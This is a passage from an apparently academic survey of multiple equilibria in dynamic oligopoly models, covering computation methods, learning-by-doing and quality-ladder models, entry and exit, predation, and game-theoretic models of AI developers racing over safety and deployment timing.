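At the start of the path, z is about 7.9. As z falls to zero, p rises smoothly to 0.921, then falls smoothly as z becomes negative, so the corner is now an ordinary fold. At z = −0.63, the path reaches the equilibrium with x = 0.40 and p = 0.7. The corner at x = 1 requires a second variable of the same kind.

Applied models often avoid corners by giving each firm a private random payoff from each choice, as Blevins and Jeong (2026) do in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*. No action then has a probability of exactly zero, but the added randomness changes the game. If each extra unit of G adds one to the log odds that a firm plays Safe, the race has three equilibria only when p is between about 0.55 and 0.85, instead of between 0.515 and 0.921. A modeller who adds randomness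 to smooth the path should check how far the folds move.

### What tracing can miss

A path contains only the equilibria that connect to its starting point. Others may lie on closed loops separate from the path. Kryukov and his co-authors plotted the learning model's equilibria at eight learning rates and found one or two loops at each, in addition to the main path. To trace a loop, the program must start from an equilibrium on it, and nobody has a reliable way of finding one. Tracing equilibria as a different parameter varies sometimes finds one.

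A modeller cannot detect a missing loop by counting equilibria either. Almost all games with finitely many states and actions have an odd number of equilibria. Away from the folds, a path from λ = 0 to λ = 1 crosses each value of λ an odd number of times, and a loop adds an even number of crossings. So the total is odd whether or not the modeller has found the loop.

The program can also jump from one stretch of a path to another if its steps are too long. In the one-variable example, a step of 0.2 from the lower solution at λ = 0.3 takes the predictor past both folds. The corrector then settles on the upper stretch, near x = 0.79, and the program continues to λ = 1 without recording the middle stretch. Shorter steps and stricter precision make such jumps less likely. A program may also turn round and retrace its own path, so a trace that ends at the starting value of λ needs checking before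 it counts as evidence of several equilibria.

Tracing also misses equilibria that its equations exclude. The traces of the quality ladder and the learning model impose symmetry to halve the number of unknowns. In the entry and exit model of Blevins and Jeong, a game with several equilibria typically has two stable, asymmetric equilibria that mirror each other and one unstable, symmetric equilibrium. A program restricted to symmetric equilibria would find only the unstable one and might report it as the only equilibrium.

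### Finding every equilibrium

For some games, we can find all the equilibria and know that none is missing. If the equilibrium conditions are polynomials, an all-solutions homotopy starts from a simpler polynomial system that has at least as many solutions, all known, and traces a path from each one. It works with complex numbers, so it can still follow solutions when they stop being real. At λ = 0, the one-variable equation has two complex solutions, approximately 0.8 ± 0.15i, as well as x = 0.5. The complex solutions become real at λ = 0.290, where they meet at x = 0.75, and by λ = 0.3 they have separated into 0.707 and 0.783. An ordinary trace reaches these two solutions only by going round the folds, whereas an all-solutions method follows all three from the start.

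The Safe/Unsafe race can also be solved this way. Every symmetric equilibrium satisfies x(1 − x)G = 0, which has at most three solutions for each p above zero. At p = 0.7 the solutions are 0, 0.40 and 1, and all three are equilibria. At p = 0.45 they are 0, 1 and 1.33. The last is not a probability, and x = 1 is not an equilibrium because a firm would gain 7.9 by switching to Unsafe. The only equilibrium is therefore x = 0, where every firm is Unsafe.

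*Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012) applies the method to two firms setting prices. Each firm has some loyal customers, and both compete for a larger group that is sensitive to price. The equations have 62 solutions, of which 44 are complex and nine include a negative number. In four of the remaining nine, each firm's price is at least a local maximum of its profit. In one of these four, both firms charge 1.76 and earn about 505, but either could earn 607 by raising its price to 25.2 and serving mainly its loyal customers. In only two of the four can neither firm earn more by changing its own price. In each of these two, one firm charges about 2.17 and sells to the mass market, while the other charges about 25.16.

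The last check also matters for ordinary tracing. If the modeller's equations rule out only small profitable changes, the points on the path may not be equilibria. Judd and colleagues also found two ranges of market size in which the equations have solutions but their game has no pure equilibrium.

Methods that find all solutions work only on small systems of polynomial equations. With the computers of 2012, Judd and colleagues could solve at most a few dozen equations this way, whereas ordinary tracing could handle thousands. Many one-shot race models are small enough, but in Emery and colleagues' model the odds of winning depend exponentially on safety, so its equations are not polynomial.

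Recursive lexicographical search instead relies on the game being "directional", which Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015) define as having some part of the state that can move forwards but never back, as on a ladder where firms never slip down. The modeller divides the states into stages and works backwards from the last. Where a stage has several equilibria, the modeller chooses one and carries on, which produces one equilibrium of the whole game. The algorithm then works through all the other combinations of choices in order, recalculating only the states that each change affects. It finds every equilibrium of the game as long as the modeller can find every equilibrium of each stage.

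Iskhakov and colleagues study a price war between two firms that can invest in the latest technology, whose cost only falls. When the firms move simultaneously, a single stage has one, three or five equilibria, but these combine across stages to give the whole game 127 equilibria with three possible cost levels, 46,707 with four, and 192,736,405 with five. They also show why ordinary tracing would miss most equilibria in a game of this type. If random shocks to the cost of investing are large, the version in which firms take turns has only one equilibrium. As the shocks shrink, many new paths appear that are not connected to the first, so a program following the first path would never reach them.

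The quality ladder is not a directional game if firms can move down as well as up, and the usual models of entry and exit are not directional games either. The deployment model of Stafford and colleagues seems more likely to be one, because a state's knowledge never falls and has a highest level.

Backward induction can also work in an entry and exit model if the modeller first narrows the set of equilibria. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) considers only symmetric equilibria in which a firm never leaves the market to a rival with worse technology. All equilibria of this type lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This restriction is a form of equilibrium selection, so the result does not rule out other equilibria.

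### Searching without a guarantee

sGameSolver, a free Python package, uses homotopies in which λ is not a parameter of the model. It begins with an artificial game that is easy to solve and gradually turns it into the real one, so only the end of the path is an equilibrium of the game the modeller cares about. In one of its procedures, the modeller supplies a guess about how everyone will play, called a prior. Each player at first responds only to the prior, and then gives a growing weight t to what the others actually do. Different priors can lead to different equilibria, and some economists have used this as a theory of which equilibrium players will choose.

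A simplified version of the procedure works for the Safe/Unsafe race at p = 0.7. If the prior is that everyone plays Safe, both firms play Safe at every t and the path ends at mutual safety. A prior of Unsafe leads to mutual unsafety. Neither path finds the mixed equilibrium, but one can reach it by keeping the Safe prior and starting from mutual unsafety at t = 1. As t falls, the prior counts for more. At t = 0.60, each firm believes its rival will play Safe with probability 0.40, even though the rival is playing Unsafe, and is indifferent between the two actions. The path turns there and t rises again, with each firm playing Safe with probability x = 1 − 0.60/t, which reaches 0.40 at t = 1. sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* uses the same method to find the mixed equilibrium of a stag hunt. The package adds logarithmic terms to the payoffs, which round off corners like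 the one at t = 0.60.

Modellers can also solve the equations from thousands of different starting guesses instead of tracing paths. Newton's method suits this better than the Pakes-McGuire algorithm because it can converge to equilibria that are unstable under best responses. Blevins and Jeong chose this approach because their model's equations are not polynomial, so no all-solutions method was available. They tried 5,000 starting guesses at each of 100 million combinations of parameters. They searched again if they found an even number of equilibria, no symmetric equilibrium, or a single unstable one, because each of these results suggested that they had missed an equilibrium. A search that passed these tests could still have missed a pair of equilibria, so when they call an equilibrium "unique", they mean only that the search found no other.

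## How common are multiple equilibria in dynamic oligopoly models?

Economists knew of few dynamic oligopoly models with several equilibria until they began tracing equilibria. The clearest example is the model in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite, 2010). The numbers below come from the version in Kryukov's 2008 thesis.

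### A duopoly that learns and forgets

Two firms each have a stock of know-how between 1 and 30. One buyer arrives each period and buys from one of them, weighing price against personal taste. The sale adds a unit to the seller's know-how, which lowers its costs at a rate set by the progress ratio. At a ratio of 0.85, each doubling of know-how cuts costs by 15 percent, so the cost of a sale falls from 10 at level 1 to 5.30 at level 15. Beyond level 15, extra know-how no longer lowers costs, but it still protects a firm against forgetting.

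A firm with know-how e loses a unit of know-how each period with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^e, where δ is now the forgetting rate. It is as if the firm had e skilled workers, each leaving with probability δ, and lost one unit if any of them left. At δ = 0.0275, the probability of losing a unit is 3 percent at level 1, 34 percent at level 15 and 57 percent at level 30. Firms choose only their prices, so cutting prices is also how they invest in know-how.

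Kryukov and his co-authors took 100 equally spaced progress ratios and, for each, traced the equilibria across forgetting rates (δ) from 0 to 1. They found up to nine equilibria at the same parameter values. They always found just one at forgetting rates of 0.15 or more, and multiple equilibria were most common below 0.1.

Real industries seem to fall in the same range. Most estimates of the progress ratio lie between 0.7 and 0.95, and studies of how fast firms lose know-how imply a δ below 0.1. So a modeller who chose realistic parameter values would be more likely to find several equilibria than one who chose them at random. There may also be more than nine equilibria, because the traces cover only symmetric equilibria and can miss separate loops.

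### War and peace at the same parameters

The equilibria are named after the shape of a plot of a firm's price against both firms' know-how. In a "flat" equilibrium, the price depends little on the rival's know-how. Some flat equilibria have a "well", which is a price war between two beginners. In a "trenchy" equilibrium, prices are low along the whole diagonal of the plot, so the firms fight a price war whenever their know-how is similar, however much they have. An "extra-trenchy" equilibrium adds a second price war, which starts when a firm that is far behind begins to catch up. As the parameters change, one type gradually turns into another.

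At a progress ratio of 0.85 and δ = 0.0275, a flat equilibrium with a well and a trenchy equilibrium both exist.

| | Flat with a well | Trenchy |
|---|---|---|
| Price when experienced firms are level | 7.31 (both at 17) | 5.26 (both at 21) |
| Most likely know-how after 64 periods | 17 and 17 | 21 and 14 |
| Most likely know-how in the long run | 25 and 24 | 28 and 21 |
| Prices in that long-run state | 7.30 and 7.30 | 7.63 and 7.81 |
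| Leader's share of sales in that state | 50% | 55% |

In both equilibria, one firm pulls ahead at first. In the flat equilibrium, the laggard then catches up and the firms share the market peacefully. In the trenchy equilibrium, the laggard stays behind permanently, even after both firms reach the minimum cost of 5.30.

The laggard stays behind because catching up would restart the price war. Suppose one firm is at 21 and the other at 20. Winning rather than losing the next sale is worth 3.53 to the leader but only 0.14 to the laggard, because a laggard that wins will most likely just draw level and face prices below cost. The leader therefore charges 5.57 while the laggard charges 6.54, and the leader wins the sale 72 percent of the time. Level firms are willing to price below cost to gain the lead because it is this secure.

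The choice of equilibrium matters more for some questions than for others. Long-run market shares are almost the same in both, at 50 and 55 percent, but experienced, evenly matched firms sell below cost in only one of them. In the most likely long-run state, buyers pay about 6 percent more in the trenchy equilibrium because the threat of a price war discourages the laggard from competing hard.

Concentration can be much higher. At δ = 0.08, in an extra-trenchy equilibrium, the most likely long-run outcome is one firm at level 26 with 90 percent of sales and the other at level 1. If the small firm reaches level 2, it wins 12 percent of sales but forgets 15 percent of the time, so it tends to slip back. If it keeps climbing, the leader cuts its price from 8.84 to about 6 to stop it. Some of the difference from the two equilibria in the table comes from the higher forgetting rate, not from equilibrium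 selection.

In a variant where costs keep falling up to level 30, equilibria at the same parameters do differ widely. With a progress ratio of 0.9 and δ = 0.04, the most likely state after 32 periods is (14, 6) in one equilibrium and (10, 10) in another.

Multiple equilibria can occur even at a progress ratio of 1, when experience has no effect on costs. In one equilibrium, both firms ignore know-how and always charge 12, which makes each worth 21 at the start. For some forgetting rates below 0.1, there are also equilibria in which firms compete for know-how because they expect the firm with more of it to dominate. At δ = 0.0275, one of these equilibria leaves each firm worth 19.36 at the start, because competing for the lead destroys some of the value. So even when strategies depend only on the current state, firms may respond to things that don't affect costs or demand.

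### Why expectations can sustain themselves

In the learning model, each state has only one price equilibrium once the values of all future states are fixed, so multiple equilibria can arise only from different expectations about the future.

Kryukov and his co-authors prove that there is only one equilibrium, even counting asymmetric ones, when firms never forget and when forgetting is certain. Without forgetting, both firms end up at level 30 and stay there, so a modeller can work backwards from that state. When forgetting is certain, a sale only keeps a firm at its current level, so both firms fall to level 1 and the calculation starts from there instead.

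At any forgetting rate in between, firms can move both up and down, so no state is final. The value of both firms being at 21 depends on what they would do at 21 and 20, which depends on the value of being level again. Winning a sale when level at 21 is worth 2.14 in the trenchy equilibrium, because the winner will probably keep its lead, while winning one when level at 17 is worth −0.01 in the flat equilibrium, because no lead will last. Costs are the same in all these states, so the values differ only because firms have different expectations about how long a lead will last.

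Both expectations can be correct only if the industry gains know-how about as fast as it loses it. The industry makes one sale per period, which adds one unit of know-how. Two firms with equal know-how lose one unit per period on average if each has a 50% chance of forgetting, which requires δ = 0.045 when both are at level 15 and δ = 0.023 when both are at level 30. If forgetting is much faster, the firms cannot both stay at minimum cost, so they have to fight, but if it is much slower, both will almost certainly reach minimum cost whatever they expect.

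Another version of the model supports this explanation. In that version, the chance of forgetting is δ at every level of know-how, so gains and losses balance at δ = 0.5. Multiple equilibria then shift to forgetting rates around 0.5 or somewhat lower.

Multiple equilibria also require real competition between the firms. When tastes are so strong that buyers hardly respond to prices, there is only one equilibrium. The same is true if nearly all buyers prefer an outside product, because the industry then learns too little to offset forgetting. Entry and exit, by contrast, can produce several equilibria even without forgetting.

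### The quality ladder without entry or exit

Kryukov's 2008 search found no multiple equilibria in the quality ladder model without entry and exit. But Samano and Santugini (2015), in *Long-Run Market Configurations in a Dynamic Quality-Ladder Model with Heterogeneity*, report that the published homotopy guide of 2010 and the same team's 2012 paper both show several equilibria without entry or exit, provided that investment is "highly permanent". In the guide, these equilibria appear when the chance of dropping a quality level is below 0.1 per period.

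Samano and Santugini say they took their parameters from the 2010 guide, except for the effectiveness of investment. They list 18 quality levels, a discount factor of 0.925 and diminishing returns to quality from level 12, all of which match the 2008 version. The new equilibria therefore seem to have come from a better search of much the same industry, and a report of "no multiplicity found" should be treated as weak evidence of uniqueness unless the modeller explains where and how they searched.

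Multiplicity where firms rarely slip is consistent with Kryukov's warning that the ladder may have several equilibria even if they never slip.

Samano and Santugini chose slip rates above 0.1 to avoid the known multiplicity. They solved each case with the Pakes-McGuire algorithm, and again by computing the equilibrium for a game of one period, then two, and so on until the strategies stopped changing. The two methods always agreed, which is reassuring but does not prove that the equilibrium is unique.

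Their results also show that an industry can have several possible futures within a single equilibrium. When one firm's investments are more likely to succeed than its rival's, the same parameters and strategies can lead to a duopoly or to a monopoly by either firm, even the weaker one, depending on luck in the early periods. So if two similar industries end up differently, that is not evidence of multiple equilibria. A modeller can calculate the probability of each future within an equilibrium, but can't use the model to calculate how likely the firms are to be in that equilibrium rather than another.

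### Conditions that guarantee one equilibrium

A theorem would be better evidence than a search, and Blevins and Jeong prove two for games in continuous time. In these games, each firm gets chances to act at random moments, so two firms never move at once. This rules out simultaneous moves as a source of multiple equilibria, but self-sustaining expectations can still produce them.

Their first theorem covers any finite number of firms and states, as long as each decision is a choice between two actions and each firm receives a private random payoff from each action. For two firms that each get λ chances to act per year on average, with the usual logistic form of randomness, the equilibrium is unique if the annual discount rate r satisfies

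r > √(λ(U + λΨ)/2),

where U is the difference between a firm's highest and lowest rates of profit across states, and Ψ is the corresponding difference in the one-off costs of acting. When firms discount the future this heavily, what they expect to happen later has too little effect on their choices today to sustain itself. With more than two firms, the required rate is higher.

The condition is very strict, and a model that fails it may still have a single equilibrium. In one example, a single firm earns 2 a year, entry costs 2, a firm that leaves recovers 1, and each firm can reconsider once a year on average. If a rival's presence lowers profit by 2, the theorem requires a discount rate of 158 percent, yet Blevins and Jeong's computer search found only one equilibrium at a discount rate of 5 percent. At that same rate, the search found three equilibria when the rival's presence lowered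 profit by 4, and multiple equilibria first appeared at about 3.1. In the full search of 100 million parameter combinations, the theorem covered only 1 percent of the cases where the computer found one equilibrium.

The second theorem holds however patient the firms are, but it applies only to two otherwise identical firms that can enter and leave a market, act equally often and recover the whole cost of entry when they leave. There is only one equilibrium if a rival's presence lowers a firm's rate of profit by less than 3.68λ, with payoffs measured in units of the random component.

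Multiple equilibria are hardest to rule out when firms act at intermediate frequencies. Firms that act very rarely hardly interact, and firms that act very often cannot commit themselves, because their rivals expect them to reconsider almost immediately. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the second theorem guarantees a single equilibrium for a loss of up to 3.97 when firms act once a year on average, but only up to 0.54 when they act once every 28 years.

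The search is the most direct evidence of how common multiple equilibria are, but it covers only this one model. It found one equilibrium in 96.69 percent of cases, three in 3.30 percent, and five or seven in almost all of the rest. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Blevins and Jeong chose, and many of the parameters they drew describe markets where the firms have little reason to care about each other. The share of cases with more than one equilibrium rises to 16 percent when one firm can make a profit but two cannot, the discount rate is at most 5 percent, and moves are not too rare. As in the learning model, multiple equilibria are more common in the cases economists most want to study.

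### Leads that decay in AI

AI competition shares some features with the learning model. A developer's lead can shrink as its AI models become outdated, its staff leave and its rivals catch up. Revenue and usage data from a deployed model can also help a developer improve the next one. Developers have more reason to fight for a lead if they expect it to last than if they expect it to fade, and their efforts could help make either expectation come true.

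This analogy is not evidence that the AI race has several equilibria. In the learning model, only one firm learns from each sale, whereas AI developers can all learn from their own users at the same time. Losing a lead because rivals copy it is also different from losing it by forgetting. The most important condition in the model is that firms gain and lose know-how at roughly the same rate, and nobody knows yet whether AI developers do. The model's price wars benefit buyers while they last, and the model has no equivalent of an accident that harms everyone.

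A race model can also have multiple equilibria without decaying leads. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability never falls, yet racing and pacing can both be equilibria. Adding decay would give firms something else to form expectations about, and could add or remove equilibria. Blevins and Jeong's uniqueness theorems would not apply, because they cover choices between two actions and a finite number of states, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can choose any speed up to the maximum and their capabilities can grow without limit.

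## What do entry and exit add?

Suppose two firms share a market that can support only one. A firm that stays alone earns 10, two firms that both stay lose 2 each, and a firm that leaves gets 0. The firms decide simultaneously. Each prefers to stay if its rival leaves and to leave if its rival stays, so the game has two pure equilibria, which differ in who leaves. In a third equilibrium, each firm stays with probability 5/6, so staying earns 10 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 0 on average, the same as leaving.

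In the mixed equilibrium, both firms stay and lose money 69 percent of the time, and each expects to earn nothing from a market worth 10. A search for symmetric equilibria would find only this one. If the firms are identical, it hardly matters to anyone else which one leaves. In an AI race it could matter a great deal, because one developer may be more careful than the other. Most of the race models discussed so far fix the number of developers in advance, so they cannot address which developer leaves.

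### Adding entry and exit to the ladder

A modeller can allow entry and exit by adding one position to the quality ladder for a firm that is out of the market (Doraszelski and Judd 2012, *Supplement to “Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games”*). With two firms and 18 rungs, this raises the number of states from 324 to 361, adding 36 states with a single active firm and one with none. An exiting firm sells its assets for a scrap value, and a newcomer pays a setup cost and starts on a fixed rung. A firm that leaves can return later in Doraszelski and Judd's version but not in Pakes and McGuire's, where a potential entrant that declines to enter also never gets another chance.

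Exit makes the symmetric equilibrium of the exit game hard to compute. Each firm must stay with probability exactly 5/6, but a firm whose rival does this has the same expected payoff whether it stays or leaves, so a program that calculates best responses cannot determine the probability. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite solved this problem by giving firms private information. In each period, every incumbent draws a random scrap value that its rivals cannot see, and every potential entrant draws a random setup cost.

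Suppose each firm's scrap value in the exit game is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, where a negative value means closing down costs money. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm leaves if its scrap value is above 0.57 and stays otherwise. Neither firm picks at random, but each expects the other to stay with probability 0.79. As the range of scrap values shrinks towards zero, this probability approaches 5/6. Doraszelski and Satterthwaite prove that, under suitable conditions, a symmetric equilibrium of this kind exists in the full model.

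Other equilibria may still exist. If scrap values lie between −1 and 1, a firm that is sure its rival will stay expects to lose 2 by staying, so it leaves even if its scrap value is −1. Both of the original pure equilibria therefore remain. They disappear only if scrap values can be more than 6 above or below zero, which is a lot of uncertainty in a market worth 10.

### Driving a rival out

When firms can leave, a leader may profit from pushing its rival out. Suppose that being in the market is worth 15 more to a laggard than being outside, and that its scrap value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The laggard leaves if its scrap value is above 15, which has a probability of 25 percent. If another success by the leader would reduce the 15 to 10, the probability would rise to 50 percent. If the leader gains 20 when the laggard leaves, this higher chance of exit makes the success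 worth an extra 5. Under the investment rule given earlier, increasing the gain from success from 4 to 9 raises the leader's investment from 0.78 to 1.33.

The extra spending is predatory investment, since it is profitable only because it makes the rival more likely to leave. Limit investment similarly targets potential entrants, by making entry less attractive. In the 2009 version of *A Dynamic Quality Ladder Model with Entry and Exit*, Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov conclude that the possibility of entry and exit is enough to produce both kinds of investment.

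A leader may also invest to make a laggard stop investing, even if the laggard stays in the market. Borkovsky and his co-authors traced the model's equilibria in *A Dynamic Quality Ladder Model with Entry and Exit* and found that leaders do this more when quality is costlier to achieve or maintain, or brings smaller benefits. Laggards then give up sooner, and the industry becomes more unequal. A possible reason, based on the investment rule, is that when progress is expensive, a laggard's gain from success is already close to the level at which it stops investing, so a little more investment by the leader may be enough to make it stop.

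They also identified entry and exit as one source of the ladder's multiple equilibria. A small game can show how. A leader earns 4 a period with a rival in the market and 6 without one. At the start of each period it can spend 2 to attack the rival, for example with a burst of investment. The rival sees whether the leader has attacked, then decides whether to stay. It earns 1 in a peaceful period and loses 1 if it stays through an attack, but it can leave for good at any time and collect 5. Both firms value the next period at 0.9 times the present one.

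Suppose the rival expects peace from the next period on. Staying through an attack is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so it stays, and the leader has no reason to attack. Now suppose the rival expects an attack in every period. It would leave in the next period anyway, so staying through this one is worth only −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and it leaves at once. The leader therefore attacks immediately, which gets it 58, compared with 56.2 if it waits a period. Both outcomes are Markov perfect equilibria, but only the peaceful one would remain if the rival could not leave.

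Outsiders would find it hard to tell predation from ordinary competition, because the same investment can also attract customers. *The economics of predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2011) separates the two motives in a model where firms learn by making sales. It splits the condition for a firm's best price into parts and measures how much of it comes from the incentive to eliminate a rival. Measuring that incentive doesn't settle which equilibrium firms will play. In the game above, the incentive to drive the rival out accounts for all of the leader's behavior in one equilibrium and none of it in the other.

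### Failing to survive together

*Simple Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2010) models firms that choose only whether to enter, stay or leave. Their productivity improves by chance and never falls. These restrictions make the model much easier to solve. As in the exit game, if a firm in a symmetric equilibrium leaves with a probability between zero and one, staying must be worth exactly zero to it and to every firm in the same position. Abbring, Campbell and Yang can therefore calculate the value of being one of two identical firms without first working out what would happen if one of them left.

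One analysis of entry and exit covers only "natural" equilibria, in which a more productive firm never leaves while a less productive one stays. It also assumes that, in certain cases, a firm that is indifferent between staying and leaving will leave. If the market can hold at most two firms, there is exactly one natural equilibrium. With three or more firms, there can be several, because a rival's presence can help an incumbent by discouraging others from entering.

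For example, suppose two incumbents earn 3 each if both stay, because together they leave too little room for a newcomer. If only one stays, a newcomer enters and the remaining incumbent loses 1. A firm that leaves earns 0. "Both stay" and "both leave" are then both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Abbring and colleagues propose excluding the second by requiring equilibria to be "one-shot renegotiation proof", so that incumbents never fail to coordinate on survival when it would benefit them all.

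The rule is reasonable if incumbents can communicate and trust one another, but a competition authority might object to such a pact. The rule also doesn't determine which firm leaves in the exit game at the start of this section, where joint survival would hurt both firms. Abbring and colleagues identify a second source of multiplicity: incumbents can be indifferent between staying and leaving at several different probabilities of staying. Suppose that each of three firms loses 1 if it stays alone, earns 2 if exactly one rival also stays, and loses 1 if both do. The expected payoff from staying is zero, the same as from leaving, if each firm stays with probability 0.21 or if each stays with probability 0.79. On average, 0.6 firms survive in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

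### Entry, imitation and the pace of innovation

Economists have long disputed whether competition speeds up innovation, and many studies of the question hold the number of firms fixed. In *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly*, Goettler and Gordon (2013) argue that the number of firms is a poor measure of competition because it is itself an outcome. Intel and AMD, for example, together had about 95 percent of the PC processor market and still competed fiercely. Goettler and Gordon therefore vary the conditions that shape a market, including the cost of entry, how easily customers switch between products, and how much lagging firms benefit from the leader's innovations. They measure innovation by how fast the best product on the market improves in the long run. In Pakes and McGuire's ladder, that speed always equals the rate at which the outside alternative improves, so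 Goettler and Gordon had to change the model.

When customers hardly compare products on quality, firms have little reason to innovate. As products become closer substitutes, leaders and nearby laggards invest more, because a better product takes more customers from rivals. Beyond some point, the market comes close to winner-takes-all. Laggards stop chasing the leader because they expect it to defend its position. The leader then has fewer rivals, is far ahead of them most of the time, and invests less. Innovation therefore rises and then falls. A model that fixed both the number of firms and the gaps between them would not show the fall, which comes from changes in market structure.

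The quality at which newcomers start also matters. In one variant, each newcomer has some chance of matching the best firm's quality when it enters. Even a small chance keeps the leader innovating after it has pulled ahead of its existing rivals. As a result, innovation falls much less, or not at all, when products become close substitutes.

Goettler and Gordon model spillovers, such as reverse engineering, by making a laggard's investment more productive than a leader's. If products are close substitutes, stronger spillovers increase innovation up to a point, because the leader works harder to stay ahead, but reduce it beyond that point. If customers see the products as very different, strong spillovers can stop innovation. A lead is worth little and laggards close the gap quickly, so the leader stops investing once laggards are near.

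### Deploying too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when two AI developers enter the market. Each can deploy its system now or test it for one period and then decide whether to deploy. A system is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays a liability L in the first period of deployment and then withdraws the system. Testing detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. If only one firm deploys early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps a market share k > 1/2 after its rival enters.

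The two systems may also share faults, since many developers build on similar foundation models. The correlation ρ ranges from 0, when the safety of one system is independent of the other's, to 1, when both are safe or both are unsafe.

Suppose L = 1, both periods count equally, λ = 0.55, ρ = 0.5, k = 0.7 and testing is perfect (β = 1). The paper's formulas then give these expected payoffs, multiplied by 100.

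| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy now** | 23.7, 23.7 | 25.2, 22.2 |
| **Wait** | 22.2, 25.2 | 28.7, 28.7 |

Both firms do best if both wait, because a perfect test would reveal everything that early deployment could. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy prefers to deploy too. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. With these numbers, both equilibria exist when an early firm keeps between 65 and 81 percent of the market. Waiting is the only equilibrium below that range, and deploying is the only one above it.

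More similar systems make a race to the bottom more likely. If the two systems are both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe system is certain to face a safe rival, so a head start is more valuable. In the example, setting ρ to 0 removes the equilibrium in which both firms deploy early.

The two equilibria in the table depend on how the firms divide the losses. Firms that deploy together split the market equally, and each pays only half the liability if its system is unsafe, so a firm expects early deployment to cost less when its rival also deploys early. Dividing liability this way makes sense for harm that grows with the number of customers. If each firm had to pay the full liability regardless of its number of customers, mutual deployment would not be an equilibrium in this example.

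Competition can also lead to too little early deployment. Let λ be 0.59, β 0.8, k 0.6 and ρ 1, so that one firm's experience reveals everything about the other's system. If both deploy now, each expects 11.5. If only one deploys, it expects 6.6, and the firm that waits expects 16.4 because it learns from its rival's experience without deploying. If both wait, each expects 9.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Waiting is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so neither deploys, although both would earn more if they deployed together.

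The firms may not be too cautious for everyone else, because Choi and colleagues judge entry here by the firms' joint profit, and a firm may not pay for all the harm it causes. In this example, society is better off if both firms wait when the harm from an unsafe system exceeds about 1.09 times the combined benefit to the firm and its customers from a safe one. Competition can therefore produce "insufficient entry" by the joint-profit standard even when society would be better off with less entry.

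A firm may also wait when the two systems have nothing in common. It then learns nothing about its own system from its rival's experience, but if the rival's system turns out unsafe, the rival has to withdraw and the waiting firm may have the market to itself. This motive is strongest when early deployment brings little lasting advantage.

Where there are two equilibria, Choi and colleagues base their main results for imperfect tests and partial correlation on the one that is better for both firms, "mainly to shorten the exposition". Under that assumption, and with L and the weight on the second period both equal to 1, races to the bottom occur at the lower risk levels they study, starting from λ = 0.5. Too little entry occurs at higher levels, and above about λ = 0.73 neither firm deploys early and the two would not gain jointly from doing so. Choi and colleagues note that including the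 other equilibrium greatly expands the conditions under which a race to the bottom can happen. It can then occur even in the range where their main results report only too little entry.

### What a fixed number of AI developers leaves out

Firms in Choi and colleagues' model decide when to deploy, but not how much to spend on safety. Firms in the quality-ladder model can drive rivals out, but cannot cause a disaster. Combining the two suggests that a leader could cut safety spending to drive out a rival and restore that spending afterwards, a danger that neither model contains.

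The game of attack and retreat illustrates this. Suppose that an attack no longer costs 2, but consists of releasing systems without proper tests, with a 10 percent chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the rival can't leave, the leader never attacks, because it would risk a business worth 40 and gain nothing. A model with two permanent firms therefore has a single equilibrium, in which the leader always tests properly. If the rival can leave, there is a second equilibrium, in which the leader skips the tests once, the rival leaves, and the leader goes back to careful work. Having the market to itself is worth 60 to the leader, so the attack has an expected value of 0.9 × 60 = 54, which is more than 40. The leader would accept a risk of disaster as high as one in three.

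The results of Borkovsky and his co-authors make such behaviour plausible, but they concern investment in quality, so applying them to safety is an inference. The behaviour also requires that carelessness hurts the rival quickly enough to make it leave, and that the leader can restore its safety standards afterwards. A developer that dismissed its safety staff to win a race might find them hard to replace.

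The firm that leaves could also be the careful one. Suppose one firm in the original exit game spends 1 on safety, so it earns 9 alone and loses 3 if both firms stay. There are still two pure equilibria, and in one of them the careful firm stays. But requiring the more profitable firm to stay, as Abbring and colleagues do when one firm is more productive, would rule that equilibrium out. The requirement is sensible when higher profits reflect higher productivity, but if they reflect savings on safety, imposing it means assuming that the less careful firm stays.

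Leaving may also be less attractive in AI than in an ordinary industry, because a firm that leaves is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. If that exposure makes leaving worth −3 when the rival stays, the original exit game has only one equilibrium, in which both firms stay and lose 2 each. The same exposure keeps firms racing above the critical market size of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Adding exit to a race model may therefore change little if the main danger is a global catastrophe, but a lot if it is to the careless firm's own business.

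Entry raises a different problem for developers that agree to hold the frontier back. In Goettler and Gordon's model, even a small chance that newcomers will start level with the leader keeps the leader innovating. If AI is similar, developers in the agreement may speed up to keep out a newcomer that never joined it. But newcomers might prefer to let others deploy first and learn from their mistakes, as in Choi and colleagues' model. And if rivals can copy advances easily and customers don't see the competing products as close substitutes, Goettler and Gordon's results suggest that a leader may slow down without any agreement.

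## Which equilibrium should one expect to be played?

A modeller who has found every equilibrium of a race still can't say which one the firms will play. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among equilibria, but the rules select different ones in the Safe/Unsafe race. The choice matters when p, the chance that an Unsafe firm loses everything, is between 0.515 and 0.921, because mutual safety and mutual corner-cutting are then both stable equilibria.

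### The better outcome or the safer bet

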